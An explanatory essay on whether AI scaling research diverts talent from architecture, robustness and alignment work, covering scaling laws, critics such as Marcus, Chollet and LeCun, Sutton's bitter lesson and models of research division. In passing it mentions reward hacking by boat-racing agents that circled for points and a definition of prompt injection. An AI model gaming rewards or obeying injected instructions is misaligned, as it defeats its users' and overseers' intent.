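# Does research on scaling AI waste talent that architecture and robustness work could use?

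## What the dispute is about

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means improving a model by using more parameters, data or computing power while keeping the method largely the same. From about 2020 it became the main way to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers think too many talented people, especially young ones, went into scaling. They wish more of these people had worked on new model designs, on making systems dependable under unfamiliar or hostile conditions, or on making systems do what people intend. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reports Chollet's blunt version of this view, that OpenAI set back progress towards human-level AI by five to ten years. Others answer that scaling produced most of the progress and that many rival ideas failed. The two sides disagree about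 what would have happened if researchers had made different choices, and they often use the same words to mean different things.

### Training and the scaling law

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of connected nodes that turn an input into an output by arithmetic. The strengths of these connections are the model's parameters, or weights. In pre-training, the first stage, developers have the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous body of text, and adjust the parameters after each error to make that error less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves or reasons.

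Compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pre-training a Transformer, the design behind most leading models, takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute C for a model with N parameters and D training tokens is C ≈ 6ND. Pre-training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

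Developers can usually afford to train a model at full size only once, so they want to predict the result from cheaper runs. A scaling law is a fitted formula for doing this. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of up to about 16 billion parameters and, correcting an earlier formula, fitted their final errors to

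L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which is the average, over a body of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. E is the lowest loss possible, since even an ideal predictor could not be certain which word a writer will choose. Hoffmann and colleagues equate E with the entropy of natural text, its built-in unpredictability. A/N^a is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The five constants, E, A, B, a and b, come from the fit. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions.

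The constants in the original paper were inaccurate because the fitting procedure stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 data points off one of the original paper's figures, fitted them again, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The refitted formula gives the following results for four models, each with 20 training tokens per parameter (roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given training budget).

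| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 |

Each row uses a hundred times the compute of the row above. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40, the next by 0.18 and the last by 0.08. The typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 8% to 12%, then 14%, then 15%, with a ceiling of about 16%. The two penalties also have to shrink together, because a model with 1 billion parameters and unlimited text would still have a loss of 2.174, worse than the second row.

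The lower two rows lie well outside the range of models used for the fit, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts worse the further one extrapolates it in compute. Loss also doesn't directly measure usefulness. Roberts, Cho and colleagues note in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) that an S-shaped curve describes the relation between loss and task accuracy fairly well, so the same small fall in loss can raise accuracy a lot on one task and hardly at all on another.

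### Three things that people call scaling

The formula covers pre-training only. Since about 2024 developers have also scaled reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts problems, a checker or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Here the returns follow a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the question and found that an S-curve fitted better than a power law:

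gain = (ceiling − starting score) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s is the steepness. With s = 1, a run gets 91% of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing, but the ceiling depends on the method. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, the ceiling on their maths problems rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

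Using more compute for pre-training tends to improve a model across the board, but the effects of reinforcement learning can vary between models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

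The third kind is compute at run time. A developer can have a finished model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, or try the same problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will therefore solve it about 40% of the time in ten tries, provided that a person or program can identify the right answer. The compute needed grows with both model size and the number of tries. Roberts and colleagues, working with models of under a billion parameters, found that once they included repeated attempts in the budget, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers already overtrain small models on purpose because they are cheap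 to run. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that extra run-time compute generally works better than pre-training a larger model when the model will process little text compared with what it trained on, but worse when it will process a lot.

Someone who says that scaling has run its course may be talking about pre-training, while someone who replies that it is working better than ever may mean post-training and run-time compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to these two, and less to model size alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, doubts that the word "scaling" still fits. In his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he says that if someone finds a more productive way to use compute, it becomes ambiguous whether that is scaling.

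For the question of talent, research counts as scaling-focused if its main aim is to make larger training runs possible, predictable or more productive, or to use them to raise benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that people use to compare models.

### Architecture, robustness and alignment

Architecture is the design of a model's computation. The standard example of architecture work is the step from the LSTM (long short-term memory) to the Transformer. An LSTM is a network that processes text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a Transformer weighs all the earlier tokens directly.

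Robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well when inputs differ from its training data or when an adversary chooses them. Some researchers now train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the model will read. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that the success rates of such attacks fell over 2025.

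Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The most familiar technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training rewards the ones they prefer.

Many projects belong in two of these groups. Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters for each token, an architectural change made to get a larger model for the same compute. The Transformer is also an architecture, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that its advantage over the LSTM widens as compute grows, so much of its value appears only at scale. Training on human feedback makes a model better aligned and also easier to sell. Anyone who counts researchers by field has to decide where to put the people who work on such projects, and a broad definition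 of "scaling" can make the shift of talent look much bigger than a narrow one.

### Four claims inside one charge

The charge that scaling wastes talent bundles together four claims:

1. Researchers have moved towards scaling-focused research.
2. One more researcher there adds little.
3. The same person would add more elsewhere.
4. Robustness and alignment suffer from the shortage.

Counting researchers can test the claim that they have moved from architecture work to scaling, but the count has to separate their number from their share of the field. AI research has grown a great deal, so the share of people working on architecture can fall while their number rises. A falling share shows that attention has shifted, but not that anyone left architecture work.

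The claim that one more researcher adds little is about marginal contribution, which can't be inferred from the average. A team of two hundred may have produced an excellent model that would have been just as good with a hundred and ninety. The Chinchilla law helps little here because it describes diminishing returns to parameters and data under a fixed method, and has no term for the number of researchers. Researchers who work on scaling spend much of their time changing the method, which changes the law's constants.

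A researcher's opportunity cost is the value of the best thing she could have done instead. Scaling research wastes her talent only if that value exceeds what she contributes now. Suppose a good engineer of training runs adds three units of progress in that job and would add one designing new architectures. She should work on scaling even if the field as a whole needs more architects. The comparison also depends on the resources she would have elsewhere. Khatri and colleagues observe that progress in reinforcement learning has come to depend on experiments so large that most academics cannot take part. A gifted person with a new idea but no chips may therefore add very little.

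The last claim is causal, so it requires evidence that more people would have made a difference, not just that models remain fragile or misaligned. The problems might be hard in a way that extra staff would not fix, or the work might instead lack money, compute, or a company's willingness to delay a product. This claim could also be true even if the second is false, because scaling teams could get full value from every new recruit while robustness work still lacked people.

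### Waste for a career and waste for the field

People who complain of wasted talent sometimes mean that researchers themselves lose out. O'Brien (2026), in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, describes Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he had reached a dead end. He thought fundamental research on them was over and only applications remained. He left his doctorate at Brown University and founded Overworld, a company that builds "world models", which are systems that learn how a physical environment behaves.

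His disappointment is evidence about his career, but it is weak evidence about whether the field lost anything by those eight years, which may have produced useful results or skills that he now uses elsewhere. Either kind of waste can occur without the other. A researcher at a large company may have high pay, interesting work and many successes, yet the field gains almost nothing from her choice of job if ten other people were ready to do it equally well. Another may spend a decade on an architecture that never works, which is bad for his career, but other people now know not to try it, at least if he published. The dispute is about waste to the field, so researchers' regret or satisfaction is only indirect evidence.

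### What each kind of evidence could show

No one can rerun the last ten years with researchers distributed differently. There are several kinds of evidence available, and each is relevant to only some of the four claims.

| Evidence | Researchers moved to scaling | One more adds little there | The same person would add more elsewhere | Robustness and alignment suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal models of research choice | Why people might crowd into one approach | When a crowd is too large, under stated assumptions | Likewise, for assumed payoffs | Only if the model includes them |
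| Publication and career data | Shares and numbers by topic over time | Weak hints from output per author | Very little | Whether these areas lost people or only share |
| Surveys and first-hand accounts | Motives for moving | Insiders' opinions | What people believe they would have done | Where insiders see shortages |
| Measurements of past progress | – | How much came from compute and how much from methods, but not per person | How large the payoff from new methods has been | – |
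| Robustness experiments | – | – | Whether targeted work achieves what scaling does not | Whether larger models become robust anyway |
| Alignment results and failures in deployed systems | – | – | Whether alignment methods repaid the effort | Whether problems persist, but seldom why |
| The fate of alternatives | – | – | Whether rival ideas paid off when people did pursue them | – |

*Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a preprint by Beichen Lu and four co-authors, who used computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 to examine whether breakthroughs draw attention towards the winning approach and reduce the variety of ideas. Data on that scale can show whether attention became concentrated, but not whether that was a mistake. They also leave out the large amount of work in this field that companies don't publish.

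First-hand accounts get closer to motives, but they can reflect the speaker's interests. O’Shei (2026), in *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research*, summarises John Langford's account of why Microsoft dissolved the fifty-person research group he led. According to Langford, the new management preferred raw scaling to fundamental research. He was in a position to know, but his account may be biased because he lost his group.

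The hardest claim to test is that a scaling researcher would contribute more by working on architecture or robustness, because nobody can observe the same person in both careers. The closest substitute is to study researchers who left scaling for that work. But they chose to leave, often because they had an unusual idea or the means to pursue it, so their results may be a poor guide to what the colleagues who stayed would have done.

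## The arguments of critics and defenders of scaling

Prominent critics of scaling seldom focus on young researchers. Some object to the research effort it takes up, one to the money spent on it, and others to secrecy or the price of chips. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, is the exception among those discussed here, because he has told students outright not to work on language models. Defenders of scaling, in turn, accuse researchers who tried to build human knowledge into their systems of wasting time.

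### Effort spent on the wrong tests

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, write mainly about harms such as biased training data and carbon emissions. But they also warn of misdirected research effort, and that argument goes roughly like this:

1. Large models began to post high scores on benchmarks meant to test language understanding, and a great deal of research then turned to measuring how well BERT, an early Google language model, and its relatives did on such tests.
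2. These models learn only from the form of language and have no access to its meaning, so they don't understand it. They do well on the tests by exploiting accidental cues.
3. Beating the tests may therefore bring the field no closer to machines that understand language.
4. Time spent this way is time not spent on methods that capture meaning, or on technology that uses smaller, carefully documented datasets and serves more languages.

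They conclude that researchers should shift effort towards approaches that don't depend on ever larger models.

Bender and colleagues report that about 26% of papers sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cite the original BERT paper. That is a lot of attention for one model, but a citation doesn't show that a paper was about BERT, let alone what the researchers would have worked on otherwise.

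The second premise is partly empirical and partly philosophical. Researchers had exposed the accidental cues by altering test questions to remove them. Whether a system could ever learn meaning from text alone depends on what one counts as understanding, but experiments can also provide evidence. A 2026 article in the publication Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes two. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that it represented the board internally and used that representation to play. In a later study, models learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, yet their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. Learning from form alone can evidently produce a working model of the thing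 described, but a system can also score highly without one.

The argument about neglected languages doesn't depend on whether models understand anything. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of the world's languages, which together have more than a billion users, have little or no support from language technology. But they report mixed evidence on whether general or specialised models serve these languages better. For four languages with little text, a multilingual version of BERT did better on several tasks than single-language models trained on comparable amounts of data. However, a survey of 29 tasks found that single-language models with more tailored designs or extra data generally did better.

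### A trillion dollars and several years

In *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste* (November 2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimates that the focus on scaling has wasted roughly a trillion dollars, much of it on chips and salaries, and several years. He argues that returns from larger models are diminishing and that the models still invent facts, generalise poorly, and make mistakes in planning and reasoning. He says he predicted this in a 2018 article and again in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, while mainstream researchers shut out other voices and whole fields such as cognitive science.

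Marcus calls the trillion a back-of-the-envelope figure. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that language models will never lead directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do or learn whatever a person can. Most of his case for waste depends on this assumption.

The scaling laws predicted diminishing returns from the start, so diminishing returns alone don't settle the debate. It depends on whether further gains are worth their price and whether the models' long-standing faults shrink. On the first question, the publication Transformer reported in 2026 that scaling still works very well and that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon.

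The trillion also covers more than research. Sutskever told Patel that much of the money the large companies raise goes to running models for users. Marcus himself gives a reason to think that rival approaches would never have received most of the money. He says investors understand scaling better than new ideas, and venture capital firms collect a management fee of around 2% on the money they handle, so very large investments make them rich even when the investments fail. If he is right, AI would have had far less money without scaling, and only a little more would have gone to the systems Marcus prefers, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

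He discusses researchers mainly as an expense. He mentions that Meta has apparently paid some experts $100 million a year, which suggests fierce bidding for talent, but he doesn't estimate how many people moved or how old they were.

### Five to ten years

In a June 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet claimed that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. He said it had caused the leading companies to stop publishing their best research and had set off a burst of excitement about language models that diverted resources from everything else. He also said that progress was faster in 2015 and 2016, when about a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they were exploring more directions.

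Chollet's comparison can be used against his argument. If the field has grown a thousandfold since 2015 and only 1% of its researchers now work on something other than language models, that 1% is still ten times the size of the entire 2015 field. His figure is rough, but the point holds for any growth of about that size. He would then need to show that these researchers get less done than their predecessors did, perhaps because they lack funding or an audience.

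He does offer part of such an explanation. He told Patel that benchmarks catch on when existing methods can already make some progress on them. One group has a first success, and others write papers trying to beat it. When a problem needs a really new idea, nobody has that first success, so few people work on it, even if many would agree that it matters.

Secrecy is a separate complaint, and publishing more would remedy it without requiring any researcher to change subject. Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize with Chollet, pointed out in the same interview that open sharing had produced the Transformer. Sutskever's later interview includes an example of the secrecy. When Patel asked him how to make models learn more like people, he said that he had many opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss in detail.

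Chollet gave no derivation for his estimate of five to ten years, and evidence against one of his premises soon appeared. Patel had told him that optimistic friends expected developers to get language models to reason deliberately by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and that they thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet replied that deliberate reasoning was the hard part. Six months later OpenAI announced o3, the successor to a model that had apparently learned to reason in much the way the friends predicted. Chollet, as Willison (2024) quotes him, called o3's result on his own puzzles a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". A broader search might still have found something better sooner, but the result made it harder to describe language models as an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI, as Chollet had in June.

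### What LeCun tells students

At the 2024 VivaTech technology fair in Paris, LeCun advised the next generation of developers to stay away from language models. VentureBeat reports him saying that the subject was in the hands of large companies and that there was "nothing you can bring to the table". In a written version quoted by The Decoder, he addressed the advice to students who want to build the next generation of AI.

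He gives two independent reasons. The first is that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they don't understand the physical world, lack lasting memory, and can't really reason or plan in stages. The second is that big companies already put enough work into them. Someone who thinks language models lead straight to AGI could reject the first reason and still tell a student that one more person would make little difference.

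That second reason applies to a student who stays at a university, but much less to one who takes a job at OpenAI or Google, where she would have the chips and colleagues that LeCun says outsiders lack. Critics who say that scaling takes talent away are talking about the student who takes the job.

LeCun's remarks at VivaTech in 2026 fit her case better. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he argued that because all the labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, none of them can risk deviating. The result is a monoculture, in which nearly everyone uses one method. On this view, a manager might privately prefer another approach but avoid it for fear of falling behind competitors. LeCun himself is a partial counterexample. Transformer reports that he left Meta and that his new company, AMI Labs, raised over a billion dollars, though few people starting out could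 do the same.

He also has a stake in the outcome. In a follow-up to his 2024 remarks, he acknowledged that he was in effect inviting students to compete with him, or rather to work on the same thing as him. Students can also lose by avoiding the dominant method. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten recalls dropping out of a doctoral programme in AI in 2016, thinking that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) was a fad.

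LeCun's alternative would learn how the world works from sensory input such as video. In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he also said such systems should be controllable and safe by design, whereas language models depend on fine-tuning for their safety. If so, moving researchers to new architectures would help alignment. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, gave the publication Transformer a reason to doubt that this holds for every alternative. A model trained on an enormous sample of human writing picks up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust, but a system that learns entirely from its own trial and error has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, for example, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Which kind of system is easier to align is an empirical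 question, so having fewer people work on language models wouldn't necessarily make AI safer.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, worries about researchers who could not afford to take part. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes her view that the cost of compute "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress". On this account, able people contributed less than they might have. The effect on architecture research could go either way. High prices push academics towards ideas that are cheap to try, which adds variety, but also stop them from testing ideas that show their value only in large models. Hooker expects the balance to shift now that adding compute improves models less reliably, and thinks this makes computer scientists' work interesting again.

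### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defends scaling in *The Bitter Lesson*. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, he argues that researchers wasted effort by building human knowledge into their programs. In chess, most researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, too, methods that relied less on human knowledge proved more successful.

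He generalises from these cases that building in human knowledge always helps at first, then plateaus and even holds back progress, until search and learning with far more computation bring a breakthrough. He calls trying to make systems work the way researchers think their own minds work "a colossal waste of researcher's time". Like Bender and colleagues, he argues that a line of research takes up time that researchers could put to better use.

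A simple model shows why researchers might keep making this mistake. Suppose that built-in knowledge is worth a factor g in compute, so that a general method needs g times as much to do equally well, and suppose that the available compute doubles every T years. The general method then catches up after

T × log₂(g) years

If compute doubles every year, its growth cancels a tenfold advantage in 3.3 years, about as long as a short doctorate. A student who builds knowledge into a system gets good results and a degree, but the work is obsolete soon afterwards.

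The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. One of his objections was that some computer architects thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. With a doubling time of 20 years, a tenfold advantage from built-in knowledge lasts 66 years. That is longer than a working life, so building in knowledge looks like an excellent use of a researcher's career.

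Bender and colleagues cite a 300,000-fold increase over six years in the compute used to train the largest deep-learning models, which is a doubling about every four months. At that rate, a tenfold advantage lasts thirteen months. Chips improved much more slowly, so most of the increase must have come from using more of them for longer. Sutton's argument concerns computation that gets cheaper whatever AI researchers do. When a company has to spend billions to get more computation, that spending should count as a cost of scaling, and hand-built shortcuts that save compute become more attractive again.

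The model also assumes that the advantage is a fixed factor, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, so waiting for more compute would never let an LSTM catch up. Sutton wants researchers to find general methods that keep improving as compute grows, and the Transformer is one. His essay is therefore a good argument against hand-coding knowledge of grammar or chess, but it gives a young researcher no reason to prefer enlarging today's models over looking for their successor.

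Brooks's broader complaint is that human ingenuity has moved rather than disappeared. The image-recognition networks of the time worked well partly because people had designed their first layers to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture. People also chose the architecture and training regime, and assembled and labelled the data. Brooks wants all this effort counted in the total cost of a solution, along with the electricity. His point makes the charge of waste harder to state, since many people working on scaling are doing design work.

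Brooks gives an example of poor robustness. A network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed-limit sign. Brooks says a person would not make this mistake because people know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white. The colour of a pixel depends on the lighting and the camera as well as the object, and the network had not learned to allow for that from tens of millions of training images. A defender of scaling would reply that more images might be enough. Brooks answers that somebody would have to collect and label them, which is another way of building knowledge in.

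### If language models do need replacing

Even if scaling falls short of AGI, neglecting the alternatives might do little harm. Scott Alexander gives reasons to think so in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), though he is arguing against people who see no need to worry about AGI because it will require a new approach.

He estimates how long a new approach might take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. In a common version, if the last comparable breakthrough was t years ago, the chance of another within x years is

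x / (t + x)

Alexander uses the Transformer's age, nine years, to estimate a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he estimates a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. He expects the actual wait to be shorter because the number of researchers has grown enormously and AI systems will increasingly help them.

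He then argues that companies won't risk new approaches while adding compute to language models keeps producing results. If scaling stops working, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, then apply the computing power they have built up to whichever one works. On this view, the focus on scaling delays AGI by months rather than the five to ten years Chollet claims.

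However, a company can only adopt one of those proposals if someone has already written it and developed it far enough to use. If scaling has drawn away the people who would have done that work, companies will have fewer proposals to choose from. The Lindy estimate has a similar weakness, because it takes the pace of discovery from years when, by most accounts, researchers were trying many more directions. Alexander can answer that a much larger field will produce more ideas even if only a small part of it is looking for them, which is the same arithmetic that counted against Chollet. Both sides need to know how many people work on alternatives and whether they have the resources to make progress.

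Some alternatives may also take a long time to adopt. Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten discuss continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. One, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that developers can't add this to a model that began by imitating text and would have to train for it from the start. Another replies that the obstacle is mostly economic, since companies replace their models every few months anyway. These anonymous comments are weak evidence, but Alexander's figure of a few months depends on the issue they discuss.

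The companies are already hedging a little more than he suggests. Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer architecture, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Those odds justify both scaling and looking for new ideas, but they don't determine how to divide researchers between the two.

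### Scaling worked, and it crowded out ideas

Sutton and Sutskever have both supplied arguments for scaling, but neither now thinks that larger language models will be enough, and Marcus counts both among the doubters. Sutton's doubt has roots in *The Bitter Lesson*, which he ends by wishing for agents that can discover things as people do, not merely contain what people have discovered. Language models trained on human writing contain many such discoveries. Sutton's former student David Silver has raised over a billion dollars for a company that aims to use no human data, so one can accept the bitter lesson in full and still regard the effort on language models as misplaced.

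Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an "age of research", in which people tried different things to see what would happen, and that roughly 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) likewise reports that before the 2020s most AI researchers looked to changes in architecture for progress, and that both Sutskever and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, credit the discovery of scaling laws with the rapid advance that followed. These accounts rely on recollection rather than counts of researchers, but critics and defenders agree that the field shifted toward scaling.

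In Sutskever's view, scaling took over because it worked and companies could rely on it. Buying more chips and data for a known recipe was sure to produce a better model, whereas paying researchers to look for new ideas might produce nothing. But he also says scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", until everyone was doing the same thing and there were more companies than ideas.

He also says that some of this effort now goes into building new practice tasks for reinforcement learning. He hears that every company has teams that do nothing else, and he suspects that they take inspiration from benchmarks because everyone wants good scores on release day. He compares the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours and did very well. If he's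 right, some of this work improves scores more than it improves usefulness, which comes close to the charge that talent is going to waste. He offers this account as a possible explanation for the gap between models' scores and their economic impact, but gives no measurements to support it.

Sutskever's conclusion that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers", suits his company, SSI, which has raised $3 billion to pursue ideas that he believes others have missed. He argues that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers, and cites several famous breakthroughs that needed only a few chips. Patel objected that people adopted the Transformer gradually, as it was shown to work at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel added that a lab with fifty promising ideas might have trouble telling which of them is the next Transformer without the computing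 power that its bigger rivals have. Sutskever replied that SSI has enough, because the larger companies split theirs among many products and projects. Most university groups do not have enough computing power to test their ideas this way.

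## Models of how researchers divide among approaches

LeCun says that no AI company can risk trying something different while its rivals all do the same thing. Philosophers and economists have built models of fields like this, in which everyone chooses sensibly but too many people still end up on one approach. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into such a model for AI, so nobody can use one to determine how many researchers should work on scaling. The models do help identify which facts would make crowding harmful.

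### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. They all use X-rays because they agree that this method gives a chemist the better chance. But only model-building would have worked, so they still have not found the structure.

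To work out how they should have divided themselves, Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the probability that the method succeeds if n people use it. One of his examples is

p(n) = c × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here c is the method's ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. The first few people add the most. If there are N chemists and the two methods cannot both work, the number who should use the better one is

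n = N/2 + ln(c₁/c₂)/(2k)

If this comes to N or more, everyone should use the better method. Otherwise the chemists should split up. They are more likely to need to split up if there are many of them, if the ceilings are close, or if a few people can get most of what a method offers. But a chemist who just picks the method with better prospects ignores how many colleagues have already picked it.

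### A hundred researchers and two approaches

Suppose 100 AI researchers can work on approach A, which looks promising, or approach B, which looks like a long shot. If n researchers work on an approach, its chance of success is 0.8(1 − e^(−n/20)) for A and 0.3(1 − e^(−n/20)) for B. These numbers are invented. The two outcomes are independent, and the field reaches its goal if at least one approach succeeds.

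If everyone works on A, the chance of success is 79.5%. The hundredth person there adds only 0.03 percentage points. As the first person on B she would add 0.30 points, about eleven times as much. The best split is 72 on A and 28 on B, which gives 82.8%. (Because both approaches can succeed here, Kitcher's formula needs the odds c/(1 − c) in place of each ceiling c.)

Kitcher then considers chemists who care only about winning a prize. Each has an equal chance of winning it if their method succeeds, so a crowded method is less attractive. Suppose, in the example, that each successful approach earns one unit of credit, which the people working on it share equally. Someone on A with 99 colleagues can expect 0.8% of a unit, but alone on B she could expect 1.5%. She moves, others follow, and they settle at 81 on A and 19 on B. The chance of success is now 82.5%, so their selfish choices have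 produced about nine-tenths of the possible improvement.

It still leaves nine people too many on A. One more person joining A at this point could expect nearly 1% of a unit of credit, but most of that would come out of her colleagues' shares, because she would raise A's chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The cost of crowding depends heavily on the numbers. Each of the lower rows in this table changes one assumption.

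| Assumption | Everyone on A | Credit shared equally | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 79.5% | 82.5% (81 and 19) | 82.8% (72 and 28) |
| B's ceiling is 0.6, not 0.3 | 79.5% | 88.5% (59 and 41) | 88.5% (60 and 40) |
| Both approaches respond five times more slowly (n/100, not n/20) | 50.6% | 50.6% (100 and 0) | 50.6% (100 and 0) |

If B is a better long shot, putting everyone on A lowers the chance of success by nine percentage points instead of three. If both approaches respond slowly to extra researchers, putting everyone on A doesn't lower it at all, because so much is left to do on A that even the hundredth person adds more there than she would on B. A critic of scaling therefore has to show both that a good alternative exists and that scaling has already got most of what extra researchers can give it, which is the second of the four claims in the charge.

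### When one person can't make a difference

The example assumes that the first person on an approach adds the most. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little, the next add a lot, and later ones add little. Suppose A and B keep their ceilings of 0.8 and 0.3, but each follows Kitcher's S-shaped curve and reaches its ceiling with 25 people. If everyone works on A, 75 of them add nothing. Yet nobody moves to B, because someone who did so alone could expect only 0.14% of a unit of credit, compared with 0.8% for staying.

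If eight people leave together, each can expect 0.91%, slightly more than those who stayed. Others then have a reason to join them until 73 people work on A and 27 on B, which raises the chance of success from 80% to 86%. Kitcher therefore sees some benefit in laboratory heads who can take their graduate students with them when they change direction. If new architectures need a critical mass of researchers, well-funded companies like LeCun's and Sutskever's could matter more than their headcount suggests, and advice to individual students could matter less.

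### Races to be first

Scientists usually give credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this custom helps to distribute researchers efficiently, especially when a second success adds little to the first, as with a second proof of the same theorem. This condition holds in AI if an alternative to scaling would only produce another equally capable chatbot. But an alternative that produced a system easier to align could be very valuable even after scaling had succeeded, and too few researchers would work on it if only the first success earned credit.

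In a later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examines how the custom can fail and leave one research programme with far more people than it should have. If some bias draws people to a programme, the falling share of credit limits the crowding but can't fully undo the bias, and sometimes it has no effect. If the researchers in the original example wrongly believed that B's ceiling was 0.1, the first person to leave A would expect about 0.5% of a unit of credit instead of 0.8%, so they would all stay where they are.

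One reason to be careful with these results is that the models assume researchers know each approach's prospects. On a project page titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg describes a kind of model in which scientists don't know at first how good the approaches are and find out by exploring. He and Ryan Muldoon have criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models.

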